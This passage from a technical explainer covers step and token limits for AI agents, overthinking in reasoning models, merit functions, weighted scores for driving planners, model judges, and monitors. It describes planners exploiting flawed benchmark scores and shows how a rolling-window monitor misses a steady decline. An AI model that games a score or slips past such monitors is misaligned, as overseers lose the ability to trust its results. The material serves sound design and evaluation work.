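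Gumus then reran three of the four agents, with a cap of 80 messages, once on each of the 24 questions where at least one agent had reached the original cap.

| Agent | Answers submitted, 40 → 80 messages | Average score, 40 → 80 messages | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 11 → 24 | 0.275 → 0.569 | 0.163 to 0.410 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 4 → 17 | 0.113 → 0.400 | 0.167 to 0.416 |
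| Qwen3.8 | 15 → 20 | 0.379 → 0.451 | −0.094 to 0.238 |

Muse Glimmer's score doubled because it submitted more answers. Its submitted answers did not improve, averaging about 0.60 with 40 messages and 0.57 with 80. The other two agents' averages also fell, perhaps because the questions they answered within 40 messages were easier. Forcing an answer at message 40 might therefore have produced some of the same gain without the extra messages.

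Luck also explains part of the gain. Of the 42 runs by these agents that the first cap had cut off, 15 finished within 40 messages on the second attempt. Another 20 took more than 40 messages to finish, and seven reached the new cap. Gumus also had to double the context window and the time limit, and a software update changed one of the settings that control randomness in the models' output. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the extra messages.

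Raising the limit from 40 to 80 messages also changed how the agents compared. Nemotron 3.5 Super had the best overall score with a limit of 40, but Muse Glimmer matched its score of 0.562 on these 24 questions when allowed 80. Gumus therefore did not treat the original ranking as a property of the models.

At least 99.5 per cent of the searches in the unfinished runs were different from one another, so the runs were not loops in the ordinary sense. The agents typically made 22 searches but opened papers only three times. They kept looking for evidence instead of reading what they had found. A monitor for repeated calls could catch the video agent's failure but would miss this one.

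### When a model reasons past the right answer

A reasoning model writes out its intermediate work before it answers and can produce thousands of tokens in one turn, so it needs a token limit as well as a turn limit. Longer reasoning often improves the answer, but the model may also reach a correct answer and then replace it with a wrong one. Researchers call this harmful overthinking, to distinguish it from extra reasoning that only wastes tokens.

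Researchers usually measure whether a model reasons past a correct answer by interrupting it at several points and making it answer immediately. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this at every line break. They tested two language models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The models reached the right answer but did not finish with it on 20 to 22 per cent of the GPQA questions and 33 per cent of the AIME problems. If one of the models, Qwen3, had always stopped at its first correct answer, its GPQA score would have risen from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent.

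No real system could stop that way, because doing so requires having the right answer in advance. The method also counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions are multiple choice, and a model that switches between the options across a hundred interruptions will probably pick the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues argue against luck as the explanation. In their tests on questions about images, the problem was more common when models had to write their own answers (24 per cent) than when they chose from a list (11 per cent), the opposite of what luck would produce. But the two groups contained different questions, so a difference in difficulty could also explain the gap.

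Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested models with different token budgets on 60 AIME problems. The accuracy of their stronger model rose from 28.2 per cent with 500 tokens to 55.8 per cent with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9 per cent with 16,000. They also report that the model gained 24 correct answers and lost 79 between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. A net loss of 55 answers on 60 problems would lower accuracy by about 90 percentage points, not 0.9, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or count something else.

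### Why some budget curves exaggerate the harm

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, argue that accuracy can appear to fall with longer reasoning even when no answer gets worse. Suppose a model is working on four problems and has the right answer to three, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. If it then finishes two of those three, only one of the two remaining answers is correct, and accuracy among unfinished problems drops to 50 per cent even though no answer has changed.

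They separate the two effects with a simple identity. Let A(T) be 1 if the answer at budget *T* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a larger budget T′, the change in the curve is

The change from T to T′ in the average of A over unfinished problems is the sum of two terms. The first is the average of A(T′) − A(T) over problems unfinished at T′. The second is the average of A(T) over problems unfinished at T′ minus the average of A(T) over problems unfinished at T.

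The first bracket measures how answers to the same problems changed, and the second measures the effect of easier problems dropping out. In the example, the first is zero and the second is minus 25 percentage points. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the curve fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Answers to the same problems improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of easier problems lowered the curve by 16.8. Easier problems dropping out also caused the falls in the curves of five other models.

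This objection applies only to curves that leave out finished problems. The main curve from Zhou, Ling and colleagues includes every problem at every budget, because they made the model continue whenever it tried to finish early. But forcing a model to continue may cause it to abandon a good answer. To rule that out, they looked at cases where the model reasoned for a long time without being forced to, and accuracy fell there too. That check does have the selection problem, since models naturally spend longer on harder questions.

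Zhou, Rong and Lin also measured the harm directly. They found 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, and let it continue from each point four times. On average, continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points the model kept the right answer all four times, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

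The much higher rates from Caldarella and colleagues may be partly due to how often they interrupted the model. Zhou, Rong and Lin checked only every 512 tokens, which gives a model fewer chances to name the right answer briefly by luck. The models and questions also differed. Overthinking is real, but its measured rate depends heavily on the method, and the lower estimate comes only from mathematics problems and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

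### Can a monitor tell when to stop?

At any point in the reasoning, let π be the probability that the model's current answer is correct, and let Φ be the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy when π is greater than Φ. (The rule that weighs gain against cost would also count the price of further tokens.)

A monitor that estimates only Φ can't make this comparison. Suppose two runs each have a 50 per cent chance of ending correctly. If the current answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right in one and 25 per cent in the other, the first should stop and the second continue. Many confidence estimates predict only whether the final answer will be right, so even a perfectly calibrated one may not show when to stop.

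A common rule stops the model once its answer has stayed the same for several checks. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping after five unchanged answers cut the length of reasoning by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 per cent. The model also reached a correct answer and then lost it on 18.4 per cent of questions, up from 10.1 per cent.

Zhou, Rong and Lin found a larger loss of accuracy. Stopping when successive answers agreed cut token use by 42 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but reduced accuracy from 77.3 to 65.5 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 77.5 to 61.3 per cent. An answer can stay the same for several checks because the model has not yet reached the part of its reasoning that would correct it.

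In another experiment, the researchers inserted into the model's reasoning a false statement that it had made a mistake and that a particular wrong answer was correct. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right only 32 per cent of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it answered correctly 94 per cent of the time, almost the same as without the false statement. A monitor that looked only at the current answer might have stopped the model before it recovered.

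None of the practical stopping rules that Zhou, Rong and Lin tried improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Even a perfect rule, with access to the right answers, would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. For models like these, the main reason to stop early is to save tokens.

**Changing answers and falling confidence.** Zhou, Ling and colleagues tested warning signs that a model was about to lose a correct answer, setting each alarm to catch 80 per cent of such losses. An alarm based on how often the answer changed was right 71.5 per cent of the time, and one based on falling confidence was right 58.7 per cent of the time. Combining both signals with words such as "wait" and "actually" raised the figure to 76.3 per cent. However, these results come from the same model and competition as the inconsistent counts of gained and lost answers,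 and a correlation with losses does not show that stopping at the alarm would help.

An agent can also estimate how much more budget it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models as they solved puzzles, searched for information, fixed software and managed stock in a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each recording and, after every turn, asked the same model either to give a range for the budget it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

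The models were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. When a run succeeded, the true cost fell within the estimated range about half the time at best. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Better performance on a task did not guarantee better cost estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more accurate ranges.

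The estimates were still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures come from replaying finished runs and don't include the computation needed to ask for an estimate after every turn. A live system could ask for estimates less often, but would then detect some failures later.

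### Fail, answer, ask for help or extend?

Returning an error is the safest choice when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. But an error does not undo what the agent has already done. If the ordering agent reaches its cap after placing two of five orders, a retry may place those two again. The program therefore needs to keep a record of completed actions that the next attempt can check.

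A partial answer can preserve useful work if it shows what is missing. The ordering agent could return a draft with three items chosen and two still to find. Simply demanding an answer is riskier, because the model can respond with any plausible text.

None of these studies tested having an agent pass the task to a person. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that agents will often ask too late, so designers shouldn't leave the timing to them. A fixed point in the budget may work better. Yang and colleagues report that most of their runs finished within 65 per cent of the 125-step cap, and that the agent was nearly always struggling in runs that went further. A monitor could alert a person at that point, while there is still budget to act on the reply.

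Raising the limit helps when unfinished runs are close to an answer. In Gumus's test, 27 of the 42 runs that had been cut off used more than 40 messages on the second attempt, and 20 of those finished. Yang and colleagues gained almost nothing by doubling their limit from 75 to 150 steps. One likely reason is that their agent always had to answer, so extra steps could help only by improving that answer. Gumus's medical agents scored zero if they ran out of messages, so extra messages could turn a zero into a normal score.

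Designers can find out which situation they are in by sampling runs that reached the cap and trying both a forced answer at the old cap and a larger budget. If they allow extensions, the monitor or a person should grant them, up to a final maximum, because an agent that can extend its own budget whenever it asks has no limit.

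## How does a merit function turn several aims into one score?

A step limit ends a search but does not measure how good the result is. Designers often judge that with a merit function, a term with two meanings. In numerical optimisation, a solver uses a merit function to decide whether a step that improves one thing and worsens another counts as progress. In system design, a merit function scores a complete decision, such as a path through the warehouse, on everything the designers want from it.

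### Judging a solver's next step

A solver tries to make an objective as low as possible without breaking any constraints. It can't judge its steps by the objective alone because, as *Primal-Dual iLQR* (2024) explains, a useful step often raises the objective in exchange for a smaller violation. The usual remedy is to add a penalty:

φ(x) = f(x) + μ × total violation.

Here f is the objective, μ is the penalty weight, and a lower φ is better.

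Suppose the solver has to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1, and any x below 1 violates the constraint by 1 − x. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the objective from 0 to 1 but reduces the violation from 1 to 0. With μ = 3, the merit function falls from 3 to 1, so the solver accepts the move. With μ = 0.5, it rises from 0.5 to 1, so the solver rejects the move even though it reaches the solution.

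Most solvers require more than just any decrease in the merit function, since a long series of tiny improvements might never reach the solution. *A Generalized ℓ₁-Merit Function SQP Method Using Function Approximations with Tunable Accuracy* (Grundvig and Heinkenschloss, 2025) describes the standard test. The solver calculates how fast the merit function initially falls in the direction of the step, and accepts the step only if the actual decrease is at least a set fraction of the decrease predicted by that rate. Otherwise it shortens the step and tries again. With μ = 1, the full move from 0 to 1 leaves the merit function at 1, but half the move lowers it to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

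### How large must the penalty be?

Below x = 1, the merit function is x² + μ(1 − x), and its slope, 2x − μ, is zero at x = μ/2. With μ = 1, the minimum is at x = 0.5, so the solver would stay there, which breaks the constraint. With μ = 3, the slope is negative all the way up to x = 1, and beyond that point the merit function is x², which rises, so the minimum is at exactly x = 1.

The threshold is 2 because x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. Moving slightly below 1 lowers the objective by about 2 per unit of violation and adds a penalty of μ per unit, so breaking the constraint lowers the combined score only when μ is less than 2. This rate of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. With several constraints, a penalty weight above the largest multiplier at the solution is enough, according to *Implicit shock tracking using an optimization-based high-order discontinuous Galerkin method* (2019).

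Nobody knows the multipliers before solving the problem, so the solver estimates them as it goes. Under Grundvig and Heinkenschloss's rule, the solver keeps the current penalty weight if it exceeds the largest estimate by at least a small margin. Otherwise, the solver changes the weight to twice that estimate plus the margin. For example, if the largest estimate is 2 and the margin is 0.1, a weight of 1 becomes 4.1. The method in *Primal-Dual Inexact Newton-MR for Nonconvex Optimization with Equality Constraints* (2026) also adjusts its penalty weight during the run.

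Starting with a very large weight is risky. In simulations of high-speed airflow, *A robust, high-order implicit shock tracking method* (2021) found that a standard rule for choosing the weight could leave the objective and the constraints on badly mismatched scales, which made the solver waste many trial steps. Filter methods avoid the weight by tracking the objective and the constraint violation separately.

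The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. If the solver squares the violation, the merit function becomes x² + μ(1 − x)², which is smallest at x = μ/(1 + μ). This gives x = 0.75 for μ = 3 and x = 0.99 for μ = 99, but no finite weight gives x = 1. A squared penalty is nearly flat close to the constraint, so very small violations add almost nothing to the score. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for planners that rank their rules. If breaking a rule slightly would improve performance, a squared penalty never fully prevents the violation.

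### Scoring three paths

Suppose the warehouse vehicle can take one of three paths, scored on clearance, progress and smoothness as before. Here a higher score is better.

| Path | Clearance | Progress | Smoothness | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | **0.69** | 0.59 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.58 | **0.74** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

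When clearance has the largest weight, the vehicle takes path A, which is roomy but slow. When the designers swap the weights on clearance and progress, it takes B, which passes very close to the shelving. If they keep the swapped weights but require a clearance of at least 0.5, that rules out B, and the vehicle takes C, which scores 0.67 to A's 0.59.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines weights and a floor in the same way. The system takes the path a trained driving model proposes, generates up to ten alternatives and gives each a penalty score with eight weighted terms. It discards any alternative that would come within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position, then picks the remaining one with the lowest penalty. If none is left, the car follows the centre of its route. In one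 simulated scene, the system rejected the path with the lowest penalty because it overlapped a pedestrian's predicted position by 30 centimetres, and chose one that stayed 96 centimetres away.

When Hu and colleagues removed the minimum clearance requirement, collisions on 36 simulated routes rose from 10 to 17, while the distance driven hardly changed. The score already penalized getting close to others, so the increase suggests that the penalty alone did not rule out enough bad paths, though the numbers are small.

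### What does a weight mean?

The weights determine how much gain on one aim offsets a loss on another. If clearance has a weight of 0.5 and progress has a weight of 0.3, a 0.1 drop in clearance lowers a path's score by 0.05, and about 0.17 more progress offsets that loss.

That rate depends on the scale of each measure. Suppose a clearance value of 1 means one metre, so path A stays 90 centimetres from the shelving. If the designers redefine 1 as two metres, the clearance values of A, B and C fall to 0.45, 0.1 and 0.3, although no path has moved. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A then scores 0.465, B 0.53 and C 0.50, so the vehicle takes B instead of A. The designers would have to double the weight on clearance to restore the old ranking. So it is meaningless to ask whether clearance is "more important" than progress until they have fixed both scales. They also have to say what they are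 measuring, such as the smallest clearance along the path or the average. *Setting and Measuring Goals*, a textbook chapter, recommends a description precise enough for someone else to recompute the measure.

A large weight doesn't always give a measure a large influence. Hu and colleagues gave a weight of 25 to near-contact with other road users and 1 to progress, yet progress was the largest weighted term in 94 per cent of the decisions made while the car was moving. A measure that hardly varies has little influence whatever its weight. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a driving score in which comfort made up a sixth of the weighted average. Only 0.14 per cent of the plans failed the pass-or-fail comfort test, so comfort almost never separated one plan from another. Overlapping measures give too much influence to what they share. For example, a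 score that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice.

### Eliciting weights and testing them

Designers can find weights by asking people about specific trades. Suppose the warehouse manager would give up 10 centimetres of clearance for a gain of at least 0.2 in either progress or smoothness. On the one-metre scale, clearance then needs twice the weight of each of the others, so the weights are 0.5 for clearance and 0.25 each for progress and smoothness. The designers should repeat the question from other starting points. If the manager accepts this trade at 60 centimetres of clearance but refuses every trade at 30, no set of weights can represent both answers, and the vehicle needs a minimum clearance.

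People often find it easier to compare complete outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest taking two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way and checking that the score ranks them that way too. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses such comparisons to revise a ranking of rules, swapping the priority of two groups of rules when that brings the ranking closer to people's choices. It also notes that the right ranking depends on the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above staying on its own side of the road.

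A language model can also translate a stated aim into weights. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a user describes how the car should drive, and the model sets each weight to a whole number from 0 to 10. The prompt requires the model to explain the change without mentioning weights or costs. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the user can't tell from it whether the new weights match the request.

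However designers choose the weights, they need to know how much the decision depends on them. In the three-path example, suppose smoothness keeps its weight of 0.2 and the other 0.8 is divided between clearance and progress. Path B scores highest when clearance gets less than 0.40, A when it gets more than about 0.43, and C only in between. If the designers would accept any clearance weight from 0.35 to 0.5, their preferences are not precise enough to determine which path to choose.

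Hu and colleagues ran this kind of test on more than 41,000 recorded decisions, multiplying six weights one at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. When they halved the weight on progress, the same path still ranked first in 69 per cent of cases. The figure was 79 per cent when they halved the weight that kept the car to the shape of the original path, and more than 90 per cent when they changed any of the other four weights. Such a test can miss the effect of changing two weights together. It can also make a harmless change look serious. When the team doubled the number of solver iterations, the chosen path changed in about half the cases, but its first point typically moved by only 14 millimetres.

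Weights can also decide which of two similar systems looks better. The driving benchmark *nuReasoning* (2026) weights progress at 0.3, comfort at 0.2 and similarity to human driving at 0.5. In its sensitivity test, two closely matched versions of a model swapped ranks when progress was given more weight. A small lead on such a score is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

### Compromises that no weights can select

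Suppose three paths have clearance and progress values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). Most people would choose the third, because the first makes no progress and the second scrapes the shelving. But if clearance has weight *w* and progress 1 − *w*, the paths score *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Since *w* and 1 − *w* add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so the third path never has the highest score.

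*ParetoChat* (2026) calls an option unsupported if no weighted sum selects it, even though no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Unsupported options can occur whenever a system chooses from a list of separate options. They can also occur in a continuous range if the best available trade-offs form a curve that bends inwards. In the second case, a weighted sum finds only the extremes, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows. Designers who explore the options by varying the weights would see the vehicle jump from one extreme to the other and might never learn that a compromise existed.

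Scoring each path by its worst value would select the compromise, with a score of 0.45 against zero. Multiplying the values would also select it. The benchmark *DriveHierarchy* (2026) multiplies its scores for completing the route, safety and efficiency, so that finishing the route can't make up for unsafe driving. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) combines the ordinary aims in a weighted sum, then multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 for each broken constraint.

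Multiplication still fixes how much of one aim makes up for a loss in another. In *DriveHierarchy*, hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.2. With full marks for efficiency, a car that finishes the route after one such collision gets 20 points out of 100, the same as a car that drives a fifth of the route safely and then stops.

### Constraints, priorities and separate measures

Designers who do not want every aim to be for sale have three main alternatives to a single weighted score.

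| Approach | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No gain elsewhere can make up for a violation | Every option may fail, and one that only just passes counts as fully acceptable |
| Strict priority order | Designers need to rank the aims but not weigh them | A tiny gain on a higher aim outweighs any loss on a lower one |
| Separate measures | People can see which aim has suffered | Several options may remain, with no rule for choosing between them |

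A hard constraint can only be as good as the estimate it tests. Hu and colleagues checked clearance against the single most likely movement of each road user. When they required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10 per cent, no path passed in 22.6 per cent of situations, up from 11.2 per cent. A stricter constraint therefore makes the planner use its fallback more often. Even with the constraint and the team's other additions, the car had 97 collisions on 220 simulated routes, compared with 117 for the original planner.

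A planner with strict priorities compares options on the most important aim and uses the next only to break ties. If clearance comes first, path A beats C. But a path with a clearance of 0.91 would beat A even if it made almost no progress. Designers can avoid this by ranking options by how far they fall short of a required value, instead of by the value itself. If a clearance of 0.5 is enough, neither A nor C falls short, and the planner chooses C because it makes more progress.

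In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) prefer ranking aims by priority to weighting them, because weights depend heavily on the situation, are easy to misread and often need rescaling. In one of their examples, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The best path goes round it and returns to the lane, even though another path gets further by staying out of the lane.

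The drawback is that the usual method has to solve one optimisation problem for each level of priority, then another for performance. Halder and colleagues reduce this to a single problem by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combining the levels into one number, much like digits. With levels from 0 to 9, a collision violation of 1 and a lane violation of 0 make 10, which is worse than the 9 made by a collision violation of 0 and a lane violation of 9. The rounding is necessary because, in general, no single number can represent a strict order of priority over continuous values.

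Many engineers try to imitate a strict order with widely spaced weights, such as 100 for safety rules, 10 for traffic law and 1 for comfort. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated driving planner and found that wide spacing was usually unnecessary. In nine of the 11 types of situation for which they could calculate suitable weights, the weights were nearly equal or about 2:1:1. Each weight has to exceed what the planner could gain by breaking the rule, just as μ had to exceed 2 in the example above. In two types of situation, comfort needed a weight of at least 89, but the usual choice gave it 10.

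Those thresholds also change as the car drives. No single set of weights reproduced the strict order at every sampled moment in any of the 14 types of situation. In one episode, only nine of 82 sets of weights still worked at the next sample, a tenth of a second later. However, a car may not need exact agreement. In simulated driving, the calculated weights did better than the strict method in eight scenarios and worse in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

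Designers who don't want to rank every pair of aims can use a rulebook. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), one rule in a rulebook may outrank another, rank equally with it or be incomparable to it. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranking rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. Because a rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules, it may not settle which of several drives is best.

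If the designers keep clearance, progress and smoothness as separate measures and discard only paths that are worse than another in every respect, A, B and C all survive, and the vehicle still has to choose one. Separate measures are more useful to the people who check the system afterwards. Zhu and colleagues describe a planner called NoRD whose progress measure rose after further training, although its plans had become slower and shorter. The measure rose because the benchmark counts progress as zero when a plan leaves the road or causes certain collisions, and more of NoRD's plans now passed those checks. Engineers could discover this only by looking at the pass rate and the progress of passing plans separately.

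### Driving scores that rewarded bad driving

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions, the scores that a system learns to maximise by trial and error, from 19 publications on autonomous driving. They studied ten in detail and could calculate comparable scores for nine. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed safely parked.

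A designer can easily write a score that accidentally ranks a crashed car above a parked one. Suppose a car earns one point for every 100 metres it drives and loses 30 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 30 = 20, and a parked car scores zero.

Raising the penalty to 150 points fixes that comparison but not the underlying problem. A crash halfway now scores −100 and a completed trip 100, so a car that crashes on every second trip, or once every 15 kilometres, scores the same on average as a parked one. The penalty would have to be about a million points for a parked car to outscore any car that crashes more than once every 100,000 kilometres.

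Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for the nine reward functions. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times that estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions was for a racing video game, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a gap of that size.

The way researchers chose the numbers may partly explain this. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way can compensate for the quirks of one learning algorithm without reflecting how bad a crash is. A very large crash penalty can also teach a car early in training never to move, so researchers have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or using a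 smaller penalty early in training and raising it to its true value later.

At least 13 of the 19 publications also rewarded cars for following rules of thumb for good driving, as opposed to achieving good results. One publication penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive way to validate driving rewards and found only the manual checks from this study.

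More elaborate scores can still leave out something basic. Zhu and colleagues studied the score used by NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software:

score = collision factor × road factor × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort)/12.

The two factors prevent good progress from making up for a serious collision or for leaving the road, but the formula gives no weight to the direction of travel. To test this, Zhu and colleagues made 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything in the formula, with one path in each pair going the wrong way along a lane. The wrong-way paths covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the scores of the two paths in each pair differed by an average of only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

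The benchmark's designers have since added direction as another multiplying factor. Adding a measure doesn't help, however, if a difference between plans disappears before the software calculates the score. Zhu and colleagues smoothed out more than 70 per cent of the wobble in one planner's paths, and its average score changed by less than 0.01. The simulated car's own controller had been smoothing the paths before the benchmark scored them. (Training a model on such a score creates further problems.)

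### Models as judges

Text has no physical quantity such as clearance to measure, so designers often use a language model as the judge, as Gumus did for medical answers. A single overall score doesn't show how the judge weighted each aim. If it gives 0.8 to a fluent answer with the wrong dose and 0.6 to a clumsy answer with the right one, it is weighting style over accuracy, even if its instructions put accuracy first.

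Designers can look for such faults by comparing pairs of answers that differ in only one respect, much as Knox and colleagues did with a crash and a parked car. They can also ask the judge for a separate mark on each criterion and have ordinary software apply the floors and weights. Anyone can then inspect how the marks combine, although the marks may still be wrong.

A model that predicts a flawed score will reproduce its flaws. Zhu and colleagues tested this with TOAD, a planner that searches for the path with the highest NAVSIM score as predicted by a trained model. These paths got better official scores, but they complied less well with the direction of traffic and did worse on the newer version of the score. The released version of TOAD also penalises discomfort and large departures from the original path. These penalties limited the harm. With them, the search raised the old score by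 0.001 and lowered the new one by 0.003.

### How a monitor uses the score

The simplest use is to require a fixed minimum score, such as 0.5, before the warehouse vehicle may move. A fixed minimum can be too strict in a cluttered aisle, where every path scores badly, and too lenient in an empty one.

Comparing a path's score with the fallback's sets a threshold that adjusts to the situation. Suppose the fallback is stopping, with a clearance of 1, progress of 0 and smoothness of 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, stopping scores 0.60, so a path that scores 0.55 passes the floor but is worse than stopping. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, stopping scores only 0.40. The comparison therefore works only if the fallback is scored correctly. With most of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined, a monitor would have let a car drive on towards a crash because parking scored even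 less. The vehicle also needs a way to call for help, or it could wait indefinitely in an aisle where every path scores less than stopping.

A monitor can also follow the trend over many decisions. In *Quality Metrics for Reinforcement Learning for Edge Cloud and Internet-of-Things Systems*, Pahl and Barzegar (2023) propose plotting a controller's cumulative reward. Once learning has settled, the slope of the plot indicates the quality of the controller's decisions. If the warehouse vehicle's total used to rise by 72 points every 100 trips and now rises by 65, something has changed even though no single trip has failed. The cause may be a worse policy or just narrower aisles, and engineers need the separate measures to find out which. Pahl and Barzegar also propose a second control loop to check whether the measures and their success criteria are still suitable, but they report no test of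 it.

All three uses share a problem when the planner and the monitor rely on the same estimates. Suppose the correct score for each of two paths is 0.60, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low. The planner picks the path with the higher estimate, which is 0.65 three times in four if the errors are independent. The winning estimate averages 0.625, and with ten such paths the highest estimate is almost always 0.65. The more options the planner considers, the more likely it is to choose one because its estimate is too high.

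A check based on different data can catch some of these errors. Hu and colleagues' simulated car also had a forward radar that limited its speed based on the distance to the nearest obstacle it was approaching, regardless of what the planner predicted. When they removed the radar limit and the smoother braking that went with it, collisions on the 36 test routes rose from 10 to 16.

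## Can the criteria be updated while the system keeps learning?

A warehouse vehicle's criteria must change over time because new shelving narrows the aisles, the floor wears smooth, and each night's learning changes the speed policy. Designers can change the model, the limits, the weights or the step cap, and each change affects different checks.

| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
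| Model | A nightly update makes the speed policy faster | Any limit or certificate based on the old model's behaviour |
| Limits | A lower speed limit near workers | The false-alarm rate, and whether the fallback still has time to work |
| Weights | More weight on progress | The minimum score, and the fallback's score |
| Step cap | 3,000 planning steps instead of 5,000 | The response time, and the quality of paths at the cap |

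Some limits depend on the world and others on the model. The rule that the vehicle must stop 0.5 metres from an obstacle still makes sense after the speed policy changes. A conformal range may no longer be valid, because engineers build it from a model's past errors. A limit that depends on the world can become outdated even if the model stays the same, for example when a smoother floor changes the braking distance.

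If the criteria change while the system is learning, a change in the scores could come from either one. When the designers swapped the weights on clearance and progress in the earlier example, the score of the roomy path fell from 0.69 to 0.59. A monitor that tracked the average score would have recorded a decline even though the vehicle was driving exactly as before. Designers can avoid this by rescoring old decisions with the new weights, if they logged each measure separately.

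Fixed criteria go out of date, raising false alarms about harmless changes and missing new dangers. Criteria updated from the system's recent behaviour stay current, but they can shift along with a gradual decline and fail to flag it.

### How a moving limit misses a steady decline

Suppose the monitor flags any output more than three standard deviations from the mean of the last *N* outputs, and the outputs change by *d* at every step. The values in the window are then evenly spaced, with the newest at one end. Its distance from the mean is about

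Nd/2 = 0.5Nd.

The standard deviation of *N* evenly spaced values is about Nd/√12, or 0.29Nd, so the limit lies at

3 × 0.29Nd ≈ 0.87Nd.

The newest output is therefore always less than 60 per cent of the way to the limit. A longer window or a faster decline increases both distances by the same proportion, so a steady trend alone never triggers an alarm.

For example, a vehicle might pass workers with a clearance of 1.5 metres at first, and the clearance might then shrink by 2 millimetres on each pass. With a window of 100 passes, the newest clearance is about 10 centimetres below the mean. The limit is about 17 centimetres below the mean, so the monitor accepts every pass, even after 500 passes, when the clearance is down to half a metre. A monitor with a fixed minimum of 0.8 metres would have raised an alarm after about 350 passes.

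Real outputs also vary at random, but this does little to help the monitor detect a trend. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the monitor flags about 0.3 per cent of outputs when there is no trend. Once a trend fills the window, the rate is at most about 0.7 per cent, and it is close to zero for steep trends because the trend widens the limits. The start of a steep trend can set off an alarm, since most of the window still holds older values. If nobody acts on it, the alarms stop as the trend fills the window.

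People have to set a fixed minimum such as 0.8 metres, as they do the hospital protocol in Onnes's example, because it can't be derived from the vehicle's recent behaviour.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Some criteria can follow the data and still come with a guarantee. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from an ordinary conformal range and adjust it after each outcome. Let α be the miss rate the designers want, and α(t) the setting the method uses to build the range at step *t*. Let error(t) be 1 if the true value falls outside the range and 0 if it falls inside. The update is

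α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)),

where γ sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the range slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the setting stays level only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

This produces the right miss rate in the long run on any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses. If the setting falls below zero, the range becomes infinite, so the next outcome must be a hit and the setting rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty and the next outcome must be a miss. The setting therefore never strays more than γ outside the interval from 0 to 1. Since each miss or hit moves it by a known amount, the number of misses can't stray far from the target either. After *T* steps,

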